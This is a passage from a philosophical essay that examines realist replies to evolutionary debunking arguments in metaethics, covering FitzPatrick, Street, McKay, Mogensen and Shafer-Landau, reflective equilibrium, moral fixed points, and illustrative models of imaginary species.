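Some people already hold views that Street's imaginary species would find natural. A strict utilitarian thinks that her own survival matters no more than anyone else's, which is close to what the insect-like humans would feel, and advocates of free love hold views similar to those of the bonobo-like humans. These people have ordinary human tendencies, so the tendencies evidently do not determine everyone's conclusions. But few people hold such views and fewer live by them, as we would expect if evolved tendencies made some conclusions much harder to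 reach than others.

### Stepping back, one stage at a time

Suppose a mother could get her daughter into a popular school by lying about where they live, and she judges that she ought to lie because her daughter comes first. At this stage, an evolved tendency to favour one's own children, as shaped by her culture, might explain her judgement completely, and she would not have made it without that tendency.

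Then she notices the tendency. Perhaps she reads about kin selection, or a friend asks whether she would say the same about a neighbour's child. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, noticing it gives her a chance to think differently. People may have evolved to judge in a split second whether a face is trustworthy, but they can still conclude from a man's behaviour that he is a scoundrel. Street agrees that awareness makes a difference. She cites Kant's remark that reason cannot knowingly accept "a bidding from the outside", and infers that something has to change when we learn that selection has influenced our values. She thinks we should give up realism.

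After noticing the tendency, the mother still has to decide whether to follow it, so she asks whether anything about the girl's being her daughter makes it right to put her first. The girl depends on her, and the mother chose to have her. But if the girl gets the place, another child whose parents told the truth will lose it.

She might endorse the tendency. She decides that parents owe special care to their children and that this is important enough to justify the lie. Both the tendency and the reason could now explain her belief. If the reason would have convinced her even without the tendency, either one would have been enough to produce the belief. But perhaps the reason convinces her only because she already wanted its conclusion, in which case the tendency still mostly explains her belief. She may not be able to tell by introspection, but it would help to consider cases where the reason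 and the tendency support different conclusions. If a child's dependence is what matters, she should think that other parents may lie for their children too, even when her own daughter loses a place as a result. If that suggestion outrages her, dependence was probably not what persuaded her.

She might instead revise the tendency. The Encyclopedia mentions that considerations of justice can limit what parents may do for their own children. The mother might conclude that she may read to her daughter every night and spend her savings on her, but may not lie to take another child's place. The tendency helps to explain why she still favours her daughter, but not why she has ruled out the lie, because it is as strong as it was before she started thinking. Her thought about the other child is the obvious explanation of the change. A debunker could reply that this thought moved her only because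 of another evolved tendency, such as a dislike of cheating. That may be true, but the debunker would need separate evidence for it.

Finally, she might reject the tendency and conclude that being her daughter gives a child no special claim on her. The tendency would then explain why the question arose and why she finds her answer hard to live by, but not the answer itself. This does not make the answer true, since she might have rejected the tendency because she had joined a sect whose leader told members to give up their children. Stepping back can replace an evolutionary explanation with a better or a worse one, depending on why she changed her mind.

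### Explaining a belief by its reasons

William FitzPatrick has worked out this half of the realist reply in the most detail. His *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* (2017) begins with an ordinary difference between two kinds of explanation. We ask what caused your headache, but if you believe that there are infinitely many prime numbers, we ask for your reasons, and you might give Euclid's proof.

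The proof is short. Take any finite list of primes, multiply them together and add 1. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so no prime on the list divides it exactly. But every whole number greater than 1 has a prime factor, so some prime must be missing from the list. For example, multiplying 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 and adding 1 gives 30,031, which is 59 × 509, and neither of those primes is on the list.

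FitzPatrick thinks that to understand fully why you believe the theorem, we have to ask whether your reasons are good. If the proof is sound, we can say that you believe the theorem because you recognised that the proof establishes it. If you deny global warming because your home town had a cold winter, your reason is bad, so we need to find out what led you to mistake it for a good one. We cannot complete either explanation without doing some mathematics or climate science ourselves.

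FitzPatrick proposes that moral beliefs can work in the same way. His example is the Taliban's attempt to murder Malala Yousafzai on her school bus because she had campaigned for girls' education. If you ask people why it is wrong to treat girls like this, they will say that it is cruel and demeaning, and that it arbitrarily deprives girls of important parts of a human life. On the realist account, these features do make the Taliban's practices wrong, and people believe the practices are wrong because they recognise this. So the fact that the practices are wrong helps to explain the belief, much as the soundness of Euclid's proof helps to explain why mathematicians accept the theorem.

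FitzPatrick calls this autonomous reflection. In a passage McKay quotes, he describes it as thinking that "transcends the micromanaging influences of natural selection" and follows the standards of a developed method of inquiry. It still uses evolved abilities and can involve emotions, but evolution does not determine its conclusions.

The Taliban would also give reasons, perhaps that girls' schooling offends God or corrupts the family. So having reasons for a moral belief does not show that you have recognised a moral fact, and FitzPatrick accepts that somebody has to judge which reasons are good. His own reasons already involve a good deal of moral judgement. Someone who thinks that a person's sex should decide what she learns will not agree that sex is an arbitrary reason for keeping her out of school. The example therefore describes what recognising a moral truth would be like if realists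 are right, but a sceptic need not accept that anyone has recognised one.

FitzPatrick says openly that he aims to defend realism against debunkers, not to prove it. He thinks he can succeed because debunkers have to establish so much. They have to show that selection, together with other causes indifferent to moral truth, explains our moral beliefs so completely that recognising good reasons plays no part. He calls this the "Extreme Explanatory Claim". Describing how evolution might have produced those beliefs would not be enough to establish it. He argues that science alone cannot support the claim, because whether people ever recognise moral reasons is partly a philosophical question.

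McKay replies that no debunker has claimed that evolution fully explains our moral beliefs. Debunkers accept that reflection shapes these beliefs, but argue that reflection depends on evolved intuitions. This describes Street's view fairly, so FitzPatrick cannot refute her just by pointing out that people reflect. He can still ask why she is entitled to a sceptical conclusion if reflection sometimes involves recognising moral truths.

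### Earlier versions of the reply

Thomas Nagel argued in 1979 that ethics is autonomous, with its own "internal standards of justification and criticism". On this view, we can no more learn from evolutionary biology whether lying is wrong than we can learn from a brain scan whether a theorem is true. FitzPatrick's Stanford Encyclopedia entry credits Nagel with a further idea, the Autonomy Assumption, which holds that people can, to varying degrees, actually reason by the standards appropriate to a subject without evolved tendencies significantly shaping their thinking.

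Of these two ideas, only the Autonomy Assumption helps against debunkers. They already accept the other, that moral conclusions need moral support. Shafer-Landau points out that D3, the premise that nothing independent confirms our moral beliefs, is a claim about the autonomy of morality. If biology could establish which moral beliefs were true, D3 would be false and the debunking argument would fail. Debunkers doubt that people's moral beliefs result from following standards that lead to the truth, and a subject can have excellent standards even if hardly anybody follows them.

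Denying the Autonomy Assumption altogether would be self-defeating, as the Encyclopedia notes, because a biologist who denied it would have to attribute her own belief in natural selection to evolved instincts instead of to the evidence. Debunkers therefore need some reason to think that moral reasoning in particular lacks autonomy. Some psychologists think moral reasoning mostly consists of inventing justifications for gut feelings, a claim that experiments can help test.

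In Parfit's version of the reply, people can respond to reasons and to the intrinsic credibility of normative claims. Shafer-Landau says more about how such responses might correct a bias. He points to abolitionists in the American South before the Civil War and campaigners for women's suffrage in societies that took male dominance for granted, who overcame strong cultural pressures on their moral thinking. He complains that debunkers have not shown that evolutionary pressures are any harder to overcome.

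This is good evidence that people can resist the moral influences that formed them. However, cultural influences vary from place to place, so a southern abolitionist could read what northerners wrote, or listen to enslaved people, who had learned about slavery in a very different way from their owners. Evolution shaped all humans, so there is no comparable outsider to consult about its influence. People do differ in how strongly they feel various tendencies, and they can compare these differences, but a bias that everyone shared would be much harder to notice than a southern attitude to slavery.

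### Old abilities and new subjects

Brains selected for survival in the Pleistocene can do quantum physics and algebraic topology, though neither had anything to do with our ancestors' reproduction. FitzPatrick thinks it is no more mysterious that they could also discover moral truths.

In mathematics, the steps from the old use to the new one are fairly easy to imagine. Suppose three enemies go into a cave and two come out. An ancestor who could work out that one was still inside would be more likely to survive. But the rule that three minus two leaves one applies to anything that can be counted. Once people had words and symbols for numbers, they could ask questions of no practical importance, such as whether the primes ever run out. They could also write their arguments down, teach them to their children and find mistakes in one another's work. Selection may explain why people can follow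 a proof, but they believe a particular theorem because of its proof. Mathematicians have learned a great deal about ten-dimensional spaces, though being right about them never helped our ancestors reproduce.

Debunkers may object that mathematicians are extending a kind of reasoning that selection made accurate, whereas moral reasoning has no such basis. FitzPatrick answers that our ancestors needed to evaluate things accurately too. They had to tell good dwelling places from bad ones and reliable hunting partners from unreliable ones, and to judge that they ought not to eat the little brown mushrooms if they wanted to stay alive. He suggests that people later extended this ability to questions about what it is to live well or be a good human being.

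Street argues that it would be a fluke if an ability attuned to independent moral truths had arisen as a by-product of something else. In a 2015 paper, FitzPatrick replies that it would be no more of a fluke than our ability to do metaphysics, because selection only had to produce general abilities that people could train, rather than a finished moral sense by accident.

The mushroom example, though, shows a weakness in the comparison. If you want to stay alive, whether you ought to eat a mushroom depends on whether it is poisonous, and people who got this wrong died, but morality is partly about what we should want in the first place. Being good at choosing means does not obviously make someone good at choosing ends, whereas the arithmetic that works for counting enemies also works for primes. FitzPatrick's answer depends on there being discoverable standards of human excellence, which is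 much of what the debunker doubts. The Encyclopedia also acknowledges that moral reasoning relies on intuitions in a way that mathematical reasoning does not, even for its premises, so evolved tendencies have more opportunity to influence moral reasoning.

Lion-like mathematicians from Street's imaginary species would presumably accept Euclid's proof, because it doesn't depend on how they feel about infants. If moral reasoning is like mathematics, lion-like philosophers who reasoned well enough would conclude that infanticide is wrong. Realists can say they would reach this conclusion, but Street will doubt it. The success of mathematics makes the realist's answer more believable, since it shows that evolved brains can discover truths even if believing them made no difference to our ancestors' survival or reproduction.

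An antirealist can accept most of this. FitzPatrick observes that someone who thinks there are no independent moral truths could still agree that people have used their evolved faculties in innovative ways, and that the variety of moral opinion suggests they have done so a great deal. Escaping the influence of selection is therefore not the same as discovering a moral truth.

### Whether the two explanations compete

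A belief can have both a proximate cause in someone's own thinking and an ultimate cause in evolutionary history. Reasons and evolution can therefore both correctly explain the same belief, though the discussion so far may have suggested otherwise.

Mogensen illustrates the point with an imaginary island where several small societies compete. A spear-maker called Giol changes the shape of his spearheads because he finds the new shape beautiful, and it also happens to be unusually deadly. Giol's people conquer their neighbours, and ten generations later everyone on the island is descended from them. Craftsmen still make the same spearheads because they think them beautiful. The spearheads spread because they were deadly, but the craftsmen's taste also helps explain why anyone makes them. An anthropologist who knew only why Giol's people had won could not conclude that taste played no part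 in why the spearheads are made.

Similarly, a belief that one should share food might have spread because people who held it had more surviving children, but that need not be why any particular person held it. Someone may have seen that her neighbour was hungry and recognised this as a reason to share. The philosopher Robert Nozick made a similar suggestion in 1981, that selection could have spread a capacity to recognise ethical truths and a disposition to act on them. Mogensen says debunkers who overlook this possibility commit the "Total/Functional Fallacy". They argue that moral facts do not help explain why a belief was advantageous, and infer that they do not help explain the belief at all.

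He thinks Parfit made the same mistake. In a passage that Mogensen quotes, Parfit treated selection and responding to reasons as rival accounts of what moved early humans to act. But natural selection does not itself motivate anyone. It favours creatures with certain motives, and it could also favour responding to reasons. If this is right, Parfit conceded too much when he accepted that an evolutionary origin would count strongly against our ability to respond to what is credible. He did not have to choose between the two explanations, so he had less need to show that normative beliefs were not adaptive.

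Giol was lucky, however. He was not trying to make his spears deadlier, and the shape he found beautiful might easily have been useless. If moral recognition and reproductive advantage are related in the same way, it was also lucky that the beliefs people formed by recognising moral truths helped them reproduce. Mogensen acknowledges that this coincidence argument, which he finds most prominently in Street, does not depend on how individuals come to hold their beliefs. His distinction between levels of explanation therefore does not answer it, though he has other objections to it.

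Mogensen is right that selection, as a cause in the distant past, does not compete with what goes on in someone's head today, but this point also applies to only part of the chain from selection to considered judgement. An evolved tendency is in a person's head today. When the mother judges that she should lie to the school, her love for her daughter and her thoughts about fairness both influence her, and either could turn out to explain more of her conclusion. Street's claim about lions concerns this later step from tendency to judgement, so debunkers can make it without confusing the two levels.

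Levy and Levy (2016), in *The Debunking Challenge to Realism*, add that a trait's history can be evidence about how it works now. Their example is Swainson's thrush, which breeds in the colder parts of North America and winters in Central and South America. If we learned that its migration evolved when the climates of North and Central America were much more alike, we could infer that the birds probably detect differences in climate and adjust their route, rather than simply following a fixed programme to fly south. Similarly, if selection gave our ancestors ways of forming moral beliefs that took no account of moral truth, and we have inherited them, that is some evidence that our own moral thinking does not track moral truth either.

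The strength of this evidence depends on how flexible the inherited mechanisms are. Levy and Levy note that evolved traits often respond to their surroundings. A fruit fly's eye normally has about 1,000 light-receptor cells, but it has about 1,100 if the fly develops at 15°C and about 750 at 30°C. Moral psychology could be far more flexible than that, and people in the right environment might revise their moral judgements until they matched the truth. But flexibility alone does not make this likely. Realists need moral judgements to respond to good reasons, and flexible judgements could respond to fashion or fear instead.

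### When a partial influence is harmless

A belief can depend on something unconnected with its truth and still be justified. McKay, who credits the point to Kahane, gives the example of believing that you are sitting at a red table. You believe this partly because the lights are on, and they would have been on whatever colour the table was. Your belief is still justified, because your eyes are sensitive to the table's colour.

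Evolution could contribute to moral beliefs in the same way. Perhaps affection for our children makes us pay attention to what they need, and we then recognise that their needs give us reasons to look after them. Both selection and those reasons would help explain why we believe we should do so.

The example works only because the light is white. In a room with a red bulb, a white table would look red too. Your eyes would be working as well as ever, but you could no longer tell by looking whether the table was red. McKay concludes that debunkers must show that evolution has influenced our moral beliefs in a way that prevents anything sensitive to the truth from guiding them. This states the debunkers' burden better than the Extreme Explanatory Claim does, because it allows them to accept that other things influence moral belief, provided that none of those things can correct evolution's influence.

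Shafer-Landau admits that Joyce's belief pill would still seem a serious threat if it worked only 70% of the time. He again answers that other kinds of thinking may compensate for a partial influence, and a simple calculation shows how much depends on whether they do.

Suppose 100 people have a view about whether Napoleon won at Waterloo. Seventy of them got it from pills handed out at random, half of which cause the belief that he won and half the belief that he lost. The other 30 looked it up in reliable records. We can expect 35 of the 70 to be right, which makes 65 of the 100 altogether. That is better than guessing, but someone who doesn't know which group she is in still can't claim to know the answer. If the 70 then find out about the pills and check the records, all 100 can be right.

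They end up with knowledge because they could check something the pills had not affected. Stepping back from an evolved tendency is like finding out about the pills. It gives people a reason to look for better support for their moral beliefs, but the support they find may be other moral beliefs that evolution has influenced in the same way.

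## Whether reasoning can escape its starting points

Street expected realists to reply that reflection can correct for selection's influence on our values, just as a compass and a little steering could get her drifting boat to Bermuda. But a compass is useful because the wind doesn't affect where it points. Street denies that reflection is similarly independent of evolution, so she doesn't think it can serve as an "uncontaminated tool" for separating true values from false ones.

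### Testing values with other values

In plain words, her objection runs:

- **C1.** Reflection about values always assesses some evaluative judgements by means of others, together with facts that are not evaluative.
- **C2.** Selection thoroughly shaped the judgements with which human reflection began, and its influence had no relation to the truth about value.
- **C3.** The judgements people use as tools in reflection come from that same stock.
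- **C4.** So the tools are as contaminated as the judgements they test.
- **C5.** Testing mostly mistaken judgements against other mostly mistaken judgements brings nobody closer to the truth.
- **C6.** So, barring an incredible coincidence, most of our evaluative judgements are still likely to be false after all our reflection.

C2 contains a historical claim, which is much the same as D5, and an assumption that selection had no relation to the truth. Street can assume this here because she is addressing realists who accept it. C3, which is easier to overlook, says that the tools of reflection are "always just a subset" of the judgements people started with. That must have been true of the first person who reflected, but it need not be true of anyone now if something else has since been added to those tools.

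C1 relies on reflective equilibrium, a method that John Rawls named in 1971 and that Street takes to be the only one available in ethics. Suppose a man believes that people must always keep their promises. On his way to meet a friend for lunch, as he promised, he finds an injured cyclist who needs a lift to hospital. He is sure that he should help, so he changes his principle to allow people to break a promise when they can do more good by doing so. Then he realises that the new principle would let him skip a promised visit to his aunt whenever he could do something more useful, which seems wrong to him. He might narrow the principle, or he might decide that skipping the visit would be acceptable after all. He continues until his principles and his judgements about cases fit together. He can change any of them, but at each step he has to hold some fixed to test the rest.

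Someone who started with different convictions could follow the method just as carefully and reach different conclusions. This does not worry antirealists who think a person's reasons are whatever would survive the process. Realists think the process is only a way of finding out what is true, so they need grounds for expecting it to lead to the truth.

Whether reasoning corrects someone's first judgements depends partly on how good those judgements are. Suppose, with invented figures, that five of a person's judgements bear on a case, that each has a 70% chance of being right, and that their errors are unrelated. Siding with the majority will then give the right answer about 84% of the time. If each judgement has only a 30% chance of being right, that falls to about 16%. Making the judgements coherent therefore strengthens whatever tendency towards truth or error they already had. If a single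 evolved tendency has pushed all five in the same direction, their errors are related, and consulting five may be little better than consulting one.

Some realists therefore claim only that reasoning can improve starting beliefs that are already fairly accurate. FitzPatrick quotes David Enoch, another realist, as saying that if our first normative beliefs are "not too far-off", reasoning can bring us closer to the truth by removing inconsistencies and arbitrary distinctions. Hayward (2018), in *Non-naturalist moral realism and the limits of rational reflection*, doubts even this. Hayward thinks evolutionary considerations suggest that our starting beliefs are at best partly reliable, though they do not support the debunkers' boldest claims. Reflection then favours views that are coherent and free of conflict, and Hayward sees no reason to think that non-natural moral truths have those features.

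Hayward's doubt should be split in two, because consistency among moral beliefs differs from the absence of conflicts between duties. Two contradictory beliefs cannot both be true, so a set of true moral beliefs is consistent, and anyone who finds a contradiction in her views knows that she has to give up at least one of them. But people who reflect usually also want to know what to do when their duties conflict. Perhaps a woman really does owe it to her sick mother to stay and to her country to leave, and nothing she could do would be right. If morality contains conflicts like this, an outlook that removed them would be mistaken. Realists who trust reflection to remove conflicts therefore need a reason to think that morality contains none.

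### McKay's regress

In his version of the objection, McKay argues that people need a "pre-reflective grasp of moral properties" before they can engage in moral reflection. By this he means dispositions to form concepts such as *good*, *bad* and *guilty*, and to apply them to some people and actions rather than others. He calls these dispositions "moral intuitions" for short, but he does not assume that everyone has ready-made moral beliefs.

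To think about whether it would be wrong to read your sister's diary, you must already have some notion of what makes actions wrong, such as betraying someone's trust. You might have reached that notion through earlier reflection, but that reflection would have needed a notion of its own. This cannot go back forever, so at some point people must have relied on a notion they did not get by reflecting. McKay asks where that notion could have come from, if not from evolution.

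McKay considers several answers on FitzPatrick's behalf. One is that people judge actions against background beliefs about human excellence. But if reflection produced those beliefs, they cannot explain how reflection got started. Another is that people learn about value through experience, especially emotional experience. He replies that our emotional dispositions are part of our evolutionary inheritance if anything is. Education might improve them, but whoever designed it would need to know which emotional responses were right.

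A more promising answer is that people can correct their first intuitions, as scientists have corrected many common-sense ideas about nature. McKay accepts that this may be possible, but objects that the beliefs people use to correct their intuitions ultimately depend on those same intuitions. People can move some way from their evolved intuitions like this, but that may not be enough if the intuitions were badly wrong.

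He compares this with a scientist whose incompetent assistants have given him inaccurate data. One of them tells him not to worry, because a philosopher has written an essay showing that careful reflection can overcome errors in our most basic empirical beliefs. Clearly, this should not reassure the scientist. He might salvage something by using what he has learned from other experiments, but if all moral thinking depends on moral intuition, people have no comparable source of moral knowledge.

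The regress argument seems to show that moral reflection has to start from something other than reflection, but it is less clear that this starting point is worthless. Inaccurate data can still be informative. Scales that add two kilos to everything can still show which of two parcels is heavier. Similarly, evolved partiality might make people give strangers too little weight while leaving them right that strangers matter. However, you can rely on the scales for comparisons only if you know what kind of error they make, and there is no agreed way to find that out for moral intuitions. McKay's conclusion also requires that the original notions came from evolution or from something no better. He thinks that culture is no better, but that is a separate argument.

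### Whether the objection begs the question

FitzPatrick replies that this reasoning assumes what it is supposed to prove, that our moral beliefs are mostly garbage to begin with. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he makes the same complaint about Street's argument. She says that reflection uses contaminated tools because evolution has saturated our values, but realists never granted that it has. Without an independent reason to grant it, they need not accept that moral reflection is just "using some rotten apples to judge other rotten apples".

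McKay answers that the complaint confuses the moral notions we have before reflecting with the beliefs we hold afterward. He assumes only that the earlier notions are probably misleading. FitzPatrick's view is about the later beliefs, and McKay argues for his conclusion about those instead of assuming it.

McKay is right that his argument is not circular. An accountant who shows that a company's receipts are forged, and infers that its annual report is unreliable, has not assumed anything about the report. But McKay is wrong to suggest that FitzPatrick's view concerns only the beliefs that come out of reflection. In his 2015 paper, FitzPatrick agrees with the philosopher Karl Schafer that reasoning does little good if the materials it works on are largely off base. He then denies that we have reason to think they are off base, since many of our moral intuitions may "spring from more recent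 encounters with value". His view therefore also concerns the intuitions that reflection starts from, and he and McKay do disagree about C2.

One can argue for C2 without begging the question against realists. For example, the evidence that birds and chimpanzees care for their young does not presuppose anything about moral truth. People also don't have to be realists to reject C2. In his notes to the Encyclopedia entry, FitzPatrick mentions expressivists, who think that moral judgements express attitudes or commitments instead of describing independent facts. They too can hold that people reach most of these judgements by reflecting, without much influence from evolution.

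FitzPatrick's objection is fair against any claim as strong as the Extreme Explanatory Claim, since debunkers cannot simply assume that nobody has ever grasped a moral truth. *Three Problems for the Evolutionary Debunking Argument* argues more generally that debunkers must either assume their conclusion or first establish other metaphysical or epistemological positions. If they need those other positions, their argument cannot refute realism by itself.

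Debunkers object when realists defend their intuitions by saying that they lead to obviously true beliefs, such as the belief that cruelty is wrong. In *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, Koon (2024) explains why this defense fails once the intuitions are under suspicion. Suppose you discover that a drug has damaged your ability to think about mathematics. You can use what you know about pharmacology to work out how to respond, but you should set your mathematical beliefs aside, even if they all still seem correct. Relying on them would be circular, like using astrology to show that horoscopes are reliable.

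This rule applies only once there is good evidence that something has gone wrong. The evidence that selection influenced our intuitions is reasonably good for parental care and much weaker for many other parts of morality. So FitzPatrick may keep relying on some intuitions, but he should not use them to dismiss evidence against the rest.

He also needs to explain how an encounter with value works. McKay will ask how anybody could recognise value without already having some grasp of it. A realist could answer that children can see red things without a prior notion of red. But red things affect our eyes, whereas many non-naturalists think that moral facts have no effects at all. FitzPatrick rejects that view, which makes his encounters with value more plausible, but he then has to explain what effects moral facts have.

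No one seems to have published a direct answer to the regress argument so far. FitzPatrick revised his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry in July 2025, two years after McKay's article came out. In the revised entry, he lists the article among discussions of debunking and repeats the charge of question-begging, but does not address McKay's answer to that charge. Jones (2024), in *A Buddhist approach to moral knowledge without god*, responds to a different argument of McKay's, that theism explains moral knowledge better than naturalism does.

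### Two imaginary species

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, FitzPatrick replies to Darwin's story about people who live like hive-bees. If such creatures were rational, the philosophers among them could ask whether they had good reason to do everything evolution had disposed them to do. They might find that resisting certain impulses would allow other goods in a bee's life. FitzPatrick suggests that their conclusions might even overlap significantly with ours.

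A simple model with invented figures helps show what such agreement would require. In it, members of two species judge how much a stranger's interests count compared with those of kin, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (equally). Members of one species feel that a stranger counts for 0.1 when sharing food and 0.3 when rescuing someone from danger. In the other species, the figures are 0.5 and 0.7.

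Philosophers in both species decide it is incoherent to give strangers different weights in the two situations, so they average their own species' two weights. The first species arrives at 0.2 and the second at 0.6. Both views are now coherent, but they are 0.4 apart, the same distance as between the two species' averages before anyone reflected. Repeating the exercise changes nothing, because neither view has any incoherence left to remove.

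Now suppose that in every later round, something also moves each species 20% of the way towards a common value that does not depend on where the species started. The gap between the species shrinks to 80% of its previous size each round. After ten rounds it is 0.4 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.04.

| Rounds of reflection after averaging | Gap with coherence alone | Gap with a 20% pull towards a common value |
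|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

Street and McKay think that moral reflection resembles the middle column, while FitzPatrick thinks it can resemble the last one. They could all accept the arithmetic, but they disagree about whether reflection has an input of this kind.

Agreement would not show that the input was moral truth. If the common value were 0.9, the species would reach about 0.825 and 0.868 after ten rounds. If it were 0.4, they would reach about 0.379 and 0.421. The gap between them is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to infer which value they are approaching. A shared need to trade with strangers might make the two species converge as effectively as a shared insight would.

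The model also makes reflection look more mechanical than it is. Instead of averaging their two judgements, the philosophers might reject one as a mistake. Depending on which they dropped, the species would end up between 0.2 and 0.6 apart. Or they might ask why kinship should matter, conclude that it shouldn't, and move to 1, a figure that neither species started with. Moral argument often seems to take people beyond their original opinions. But the philosophers would need a reason for that conclusion, and a debunker will ask where the reason came from.

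### Formal principles

Huemer proposed some principles that selection is unlikely to have distorted. Shafer-Landau quotes two of them. One is that if one thing is better than a second, and the second better than a third, the first is better than the third. The other is that if it is wrong to do one thing and wrong to do another, it is wrong to do both.

These principles can expose mistakes. Someone might think it is better to save a child than a painting, a painting than a dog, and a dog than a child. That person has to change at least one of these views, but the principles do not determine which. Shafer-Landau objects that the principles cannot support any particular substantive moral belief over others, even when combined with non-moral facts.

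If a ranking satisfies the principle about "better", so does its reverse. For example, a ranking that puts kindness above indifference and indifference above cruelty satisfies the principle, and so does one that puts cruelty first and kindness last. The principle about wrongness is consistent with thinking that nothing is wrong, and also with thinking that everything is. In the two-species example, both 0.2 and 0.6 are compatible with both principles.

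The principle that we should treat like cases alike does not settle how much weight the two species should give strangers. It implies that both should give strangers a weight of 1 if kin and strangers are alike in every way that matters, but the species disagree about whether kinship matters. Formal principles can therefore force people to revise their views, sometimes drastically, but how they revise them depends on which of their other judgements they trust most.

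### Moral fixed points

In a 2014 paper, Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau suggested an input with much more content. They argue that some moral claims, which they call "moral fixed points", are conceptual truths. Just as anyone who understands the word "bachelor" can work out that bachelors are unmarried, anyone who fully understands "cruelty" and "wrong" is in a position to know that cruelty is wrong. Debunkers don't usually claim that evolution has damaged our ability to understand concepts, so this knowledge might survive their arguments.

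Shafer-Landau sketched an earlier version in 2012. He suggested that anyone who understands but rejects the claim that genocide, rape, betrayal and sadism have wrong-making features is using "wrong" for a different concept from ours. If so, realists can rely on the claim without assuming that their moral faculties are reliable. Street treats it as an open possibility that our survival is bad and our children's lives are worthless. If the concept of morality rules out most such views in advance, we would need less luck for evolution to have left us with roughly true moral beliefs.

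McKay objects that knowing a concept usually tells you only what would be true of a thing if the concept applied to it. Anyone who understands the word "mermaid" knows that any mermaid would have a tail, but this doesn't show that mermaids exist. Likewise, it may be a conceptual truth that cruel acts are wrong, even if no act is cruel in that sense. What we call cruelty might be "pseudo-cruelty", which looks the same but lacks the moral properties.

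Cuneo and Shafer-Landau could avoid this by describing cruelty without moral terms, for instance as causing someone intense pain purely for fun. Such acts exist. McKay replies that moral concepts would then be reducible to empirical ones, which he finds very hard to believe. That does not seem to follow, since being scarlet entails being coloured, but nobody thinks that being coloured is reducible to being scarlet. However, someone can apparently understand exactly what hurting a person for fun is and still ask whether it is wrong, and defenders of fixed points have to explain how that is possible.

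McKay also points out that error theorists, who think moral judgements express beliefs that are always false, fully understand moral concepts and still deny the fixed points. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau answer that conceptual truths need not be obvious. McKay finds it implausible that experts would miss a conceptual truth that practically everybody else believes. But experts do sometimes deny what looks like a conceptual truth. For example, the logician Graham Priest knows what "not" means and believes that some contradictions are true. So this objection is weaker than the one about mermaids.

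Street's lion-like people raise a different difficulty. Suppose their nearest equivalent of "wrong" does not apply to killing another male's offspring. If the fixed points are conceptual truths, these people need not be mistaken about what is wrong, since they may be using a different concept. But they will go on killing infants and think they have every reason to. That killing infants counts as wrong under our concept gives them no reason to use it. Realists wanted to say that the lion-like people were getting something wrong, and a fact about the meaning of our words doesn't seem enough to show that.

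Fixed points, even if they work, may settle only extreme cases. The two imaginary species could agree that torturing strangers for fun is wrong and still disagree about whether a stranger counts for 0.2 or 0.6. Shafer-Landau hopes to use such points as a secure basis for the Natural Reply, but admits the idea needs more development.

### Facts and logic

Non-moral facts are a less controversial input, because both species can discover them by ordinary means. They might learn, for example, that strangers feel as much pain as kin do. If both already think pain matters but had assumed strangers feel less of it, this discovery could bring their moral views much closer. People have often defended moral views with false claims about what others were capable of, so correcting such claims can change those views considerably.

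An appeal to non-moral facts works only on people who already have suitable values. If the members of the first species always knew that strangers feel pain but care less about it, pointing this out will not persuade them. Most philosophers accept that non-moral claims alone do not support substantive moral conclusions, and this is part of the reasoning behind D3.

Arthur Prior produced an apparent counterexample in 1960, which Shafer-Landau mentions in a note. From "Grass is blue", we can validly infer "Either grass is blue or smoking is immoral". If that conclusion counts as a moral claim, we have derived a moral claim from a non-moral one. If it doesn't, we can add another non-moral premise, that grass is not blue, and infer that smoking is immoral.

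No one could learn from either version that smoking is immoral. The first depends on the false premise that grass is blue. In the second, since grass isn't blue, the either-or claim is true only if smoking is immoral, so we normally couldn't know the claim without already knowing that smoking is immoral. Shafer-Landau therefore sets such cases aside as trivial.

None of these inputs would clearly lead the two species to the same moral conclusions. Debunking arguments don't threaten formal principles or facts, but these lead to moral conclusions only when combined with other values. Fixed points supply values only if we can explain why everyone should use our moral concepts. The recognition of reasons that FitzPatrick describes would bring the species closer together if it exists, since philosophers in both could come to see that a stranger's pain is a reason to help. But debunkers doubt this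 input most.

### Mathematics, science and philosophy

Realists point out that evolution also supplied the starting points for mathematics, science and philosophy. If reflection cannot escape its starting points, they ask, why should that undermine only morality? Shafer-Landau makes a similar point about perception. Our senses lead us to only a few of the countless possible beliefs about our surroundings. If we could not take any of those beliefs for granted when asking whether our senses are reliable, we would have to conclude that perception gives us no knowledge. Almost no one, debunkers included, accepts that conclusion.

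McKay replies that he objects to the beliefs moral reflection starts from, not to reflection itself. He argues that selection favoured roughly true beliefs about numbers and about causes and effects, but gives us no similar reason to trust our first moral beliefs.

For perception, simple arithmetic and everyday reasoning about causes, this is a good reply. In science, the difference may be even greater than McKay suggests. The Earth seems to stand still, and for a long time most astronomers started from that belief. They corrected it because they kept making new observations of the planets that did not depend on what they already believed about the Earth. People may be able to correct a bad starting point if they keep getting new evidence, so it matters a great deal whether moral reflection has any equivalent of observation.

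Philosophy is harder for McKay to defend. He begins by asking about science, mathematics and philosophy, but lists only mathematics, science and logic as having sound starting points. Philosophers also rely on intuitions about what is possible or what counts as knowledge. One example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is the claim that if water is H₂O, then it is H₂O in every possible world. It is hard to see how being right about other possible worlds would have helped anyone survive. McKay could accept doubts about some metaphysics, but doubts about philosophy in general would also apply to his own argument.

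FitzPatrick accuses the biologist E. O. Wilson of overlooking a similar problem. Wilson suggested that "genetic algorithms" underlie moral and theological reflection, while assuming that his own reflections on biology and morality were free of them. FitzPatrick sees no obvious boundary between Wilson's reasoning and the more sophisticated moral reasoning that people have engaged in for millennia. McKay would say that the two differ in their starting points. This answers the charge for Wilson's biology, but less clearly for the step from biology to a conclusion about what we ought to believe.

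That step relies on an epistemic principle, such as the principle that we should give up beliefs when we have good evidence that their source is unreliable. Epistemic principles are about what we have reason to believe, so if realism about reasons is true, the evolutionary argument may undermine them too. Several critics, including Vavova as well as Levy and Levy, have therefore suggested that the argument undermines itself.

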